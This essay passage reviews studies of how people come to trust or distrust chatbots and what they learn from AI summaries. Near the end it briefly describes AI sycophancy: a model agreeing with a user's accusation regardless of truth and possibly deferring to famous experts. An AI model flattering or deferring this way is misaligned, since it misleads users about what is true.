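In a fourth experiment, which gave everyone feedback, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers. GPT-5 won 83% of its disagreements in the first conversation, compared with 50% for the human advisers. By the fifth conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. The human advisers' record made no clear difference (51% and 45%). Trust in the AI started high, so mistakes could lower it much more than successes could raise it. The five conversations were short and took place in one sitting, so the results may not resemble what happens over months.

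Feedback helped Shaw and Nave's participants too, though it was combined with pay. Some of Dreyfuss and Raux's participants still overused an AI after 60 results. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) looked more closely at how people respond to each result, reanalysing data from 240 people who each made 30 AI-assisted decisions on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After every decision, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right in future.

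On average, people changed their estimates about half as much as they should have under a rule like the one in the student example. They left the estimate unchanged in 67.3% of cases, and when they did change it, the change was close to the right size.

The rule often calls for very small changes, so people who leave their estimates unchanged aren't necessarily being stubborn. Someone who starts at 80%, and gives that estimate the weight of ten observed answers, should go up to 82% after a success and down to 73% after a failure. Many people wouldn't bother to move a slider two points. Biswas and colleagues warn that an unchanged report may hide a small change of mind, and they found that people were more likely to revise their estimates after a surprising result.

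### After a noticed error

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) found that trust in a robot on construction tasks fell after the robot failed and partly recovered after it apologised. In one task, trust was 74.2 after the robot succeeded and 54.1 after it failed. The robot then apologised with a sad face, which raised trust to 61.8 and so recovered 38% of the loss. In the other task, the apology recovered 44%.

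People may respond differently to a chatbot, which has no face and fails in less visible ways. If they respond similarly, some of the trust they regain is unearned, because an apology is no evidence that the next answer will be better. A chatbot can apologise for a wrong figure and give another wrong one in the same sentence.

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people online, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, to learn how people adjust in everyday use. Many of the questions were open-ended. Of the 187 who used language models, 68% said they had encountered a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact, and another 14% weren't sure.

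When asked how this had affected their trust, 49% of participants said it had not, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a significant one. At least two people in the last group seem to have lost their trust during the survey, when they saw its example of a hallucination. Most people kept using the chatbot, but many said they were more careful when it mattered. One participant relied heavily on ChatGPT for everyday questions and purchases but never trusted it on important and complex questions outside their own knowledge, although some purchases, such as a heat pump, fall into both categories.

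People probably overstate how much they check. In the survey, 38% said they always verified what they were told and only 11% said they never did. In *The Decision to Verify*, which tracked what people did, about 32% never opened an ordinary web page. Ryser and colleagues also noticed that some people contradicted themselves, such as by saying they verified everything and then admitting they relied on summaries without question.

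### Errors nobody notices

One participant in the survey checked answers only if they seemed wrong or unclear. This saves time, but it means that a plausible error never enters the chatbot's record. Suppose a chatbot is right with probability a, and the user notices a share d of its errors. If he takes every other answer to be right, the chatbot appears to be right with probability

1 − (1 − a)d

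If a chatbot is right 80% of the time and its user notices a quarter of its errors, it will seem to be right 95% of the time. The user has a 36% chance of getting through 20 answers without noticing a mistake, and more use will make them more confident in the wrong figure of 95%. A quarter is the share of minor errors that people caught in the experiment with the question about the sun's colour.

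Judging by the mistakes he notices can also lead him to choose the worse chatbot. If a second one is right 90% of the time but its mistakes are odd enough that he notices 80% of them, it will seem to be right only 92% of the time. He will prefer the first, even though it is wrong twice as often.

He can get a fairer record by thoroughly checking a random sample of answers, including ones that look fine. If he did this for 20 answers from the chatbot that is right 80% of the time, and his checks caught every error, he would have about a 1% chance of finding nothing wrong.

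Trust can also rise for reasons unrelated to the AI's track record. Mizrak, Kirgiz and Demirel (2026), in *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, had 462 working adults make six judgments with an AI that always recommended the option they hadn't chosen. For some participants, the AI first acknowledged their perspective and called their choice understandable. This raised their odds of switching to a right answer by 80% and to a wrong one by 51%, though the difference between those effects could be due to chance. A chatbot that remembers the householder's cold bedroom may seem to know more about heat pumps than before, although it has only learned more about him.

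### Learning from summaries

Even if the householder never learns how reliable his chatbot is, he might learn enough about heating from it to catch more of its errors. *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 people that compared learning about a subject from a large language model with learning about it through web search.

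*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several of the experiments. In the first, 1,104 people used either Google or ChatGPT to learn how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for a friend. Those who used ChatGPT spent less time learning, felt they had learned less, and wrote shorter advice that varied less from person to person. *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (infoDOCKET, 2025) reports another experiment, in which 1,501 readers who didn't know where the advice came from found the kind of advice the ChatGPT group wrote less helpful and less trustworthy.

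The difference remained when Melumad and Yun gave 1,979 people the same facts, either as linked web pages or as a single summary, so it can't be explained just by people coming across more facts when they browse the web. It also remained when both groups used Google and one of them read its AI Overview. Adding web links to the summaries didn't help, and Melumad writes in ScienceAlert that people who had received a summary weren't motivated to open the sources.

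The advice people write depends on their effort as well as their knowledge, and these participants earned no more for writing better advice. Someone about to spend thousands of pounds on a heating system might read a summary more carefully. Participants who learned from summaries also said they had learned less, so they weren't greatly overestimating what they had learned.

Other studies find that language models help people learn. *The calculator analogy* reports that four large meta-analyses from 2025 found moderate to large gains in achievement, though there are no long-term studies yet. In *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, personalised learning aids raised knowledge by about half a standard deviation on average across 12 trials with 955 students. The results varied so much that a new trial could plausibly find anything from a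 large loss to a very large gain.

These results don't necessarily conflict with Melumad and Yun's. A learning aid can make a student work through exercises, whereas a summary selects and combines sources for him. A student can also be busy without learning. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more engagement than a control group but did worse on a test.

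### Judging one's own work

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with an AI's help. Participants scored 3 points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by 4 points. A second study with 452 people replicated the findings. Participants who knew more about AI were more confident but judged their performance less accurately.

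*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) offers a possible reason. People normally notice when they are struggling with a problem, which leads them to check their work. Instant, fluent answers remove the struggle and therefore this cue to check.

However, people may also overestimate themselves on such problems without AI, and the comparison population can't show whether they do because it never estimated its scores. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) made the comparison directly by having 704 people in five groups, one of them without AI, predict their scores on a six-question final test. Every group underestimated itself, by 0.93 points without AI and 0.53 with an ordinary AI assistant, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance. Participants' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well without AI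 (AUC 0.75) and with it (0.70). So using AI doesn't always make people overrate themselves.

The householder could test how much he has learned by closing the chat and explaining to a friend why his radiators matter. If he can't, he will have trouble judging what the installer tells him.

### Whether experts are more exposed

Users' wording and earlier messages shape the answers they get, so when they judge an answer, they are partly judging something they helped to produce. Ximenes (2026), in *Co-Construction Blindness and Asymmetric Epistemic Vulnerability in Human-LLM Interaction*, argues that users fail to recognise this, and that warnings to verify the output worsen the problem by treating them as outside inspectors. On this view, expertise in a subject doesn't help, because users need to understand how language models work, and an expert's mistakes do more damage because other people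 believe them.

Ximenes's main case is the biologist Richard Dawkins, who wrote in May 2026 that three days of conversation with a chatbot had convinced him it was conscious. Ximenes adds that models may defer to famous people whose work they trained on, and so treat an expert more gently than a stranger.

The evidence for this is one case and one chat, with no experiment. In the chat, Ximenes accused a model of having been too defensive of Dawkins, and it agreed and attributed this to its training data. A sycophantic model would have agreed even if the accusation had been false. The Dawkins case is also hard to generalise from, because no available test could have shown him whether he was right, whereas experts who ask about their own field can often find out. Researchers could test the claim about deference by sending a model the same flawed argument under a famous name and an unknown one.

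The part about users shaping answers is much more plausible, since sycophancy works in much the same way.

### Teaching people what a model knows

Some evidence suggests that people can learn from an AI something no person knew. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that people might learn.

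They represented each concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, which they found by comparing the lines of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it rejected. They kept only concepts that were both teachable and new. A concept was teachable if a weaker network trained on example positions got better at choosing AlphaZero's moves in unseen positions of the same type. It was new if AlphaZero's games expressed it better than human games did.

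Four top grandmasters solved a set of puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then solved new puzzles. All four did better the second time, but there were only four people and no comparison group, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The grandmasters also had decades of training that helped them work out the idea behind a move. A beginner would probably learn very little from the same moves, and a householder's knowledge of heating is closer to the beginner's knowledge of chess.

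Been Kim, who worked on the chess study, has since proposed with other researchers that models should do more of the teaching. In *Because We Have LLMs, We Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Kim, Hewitt and colleagues describe a model that works out over several turns what users already understand and uses this to help them understand the model. They compare the model to a teacher whose success depends on what the student has grasped. They acknowledge that the method suits cooperative models better than ones that might deceive, and that it is hard to evaluate because users' replies are part of the process.

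Such a model would have to work out what the householder misunderstands about radiators before explaining them to him. Li, Chen and colleagues found that models did poorly at a similar task, predicting which exam questions students would find hard.
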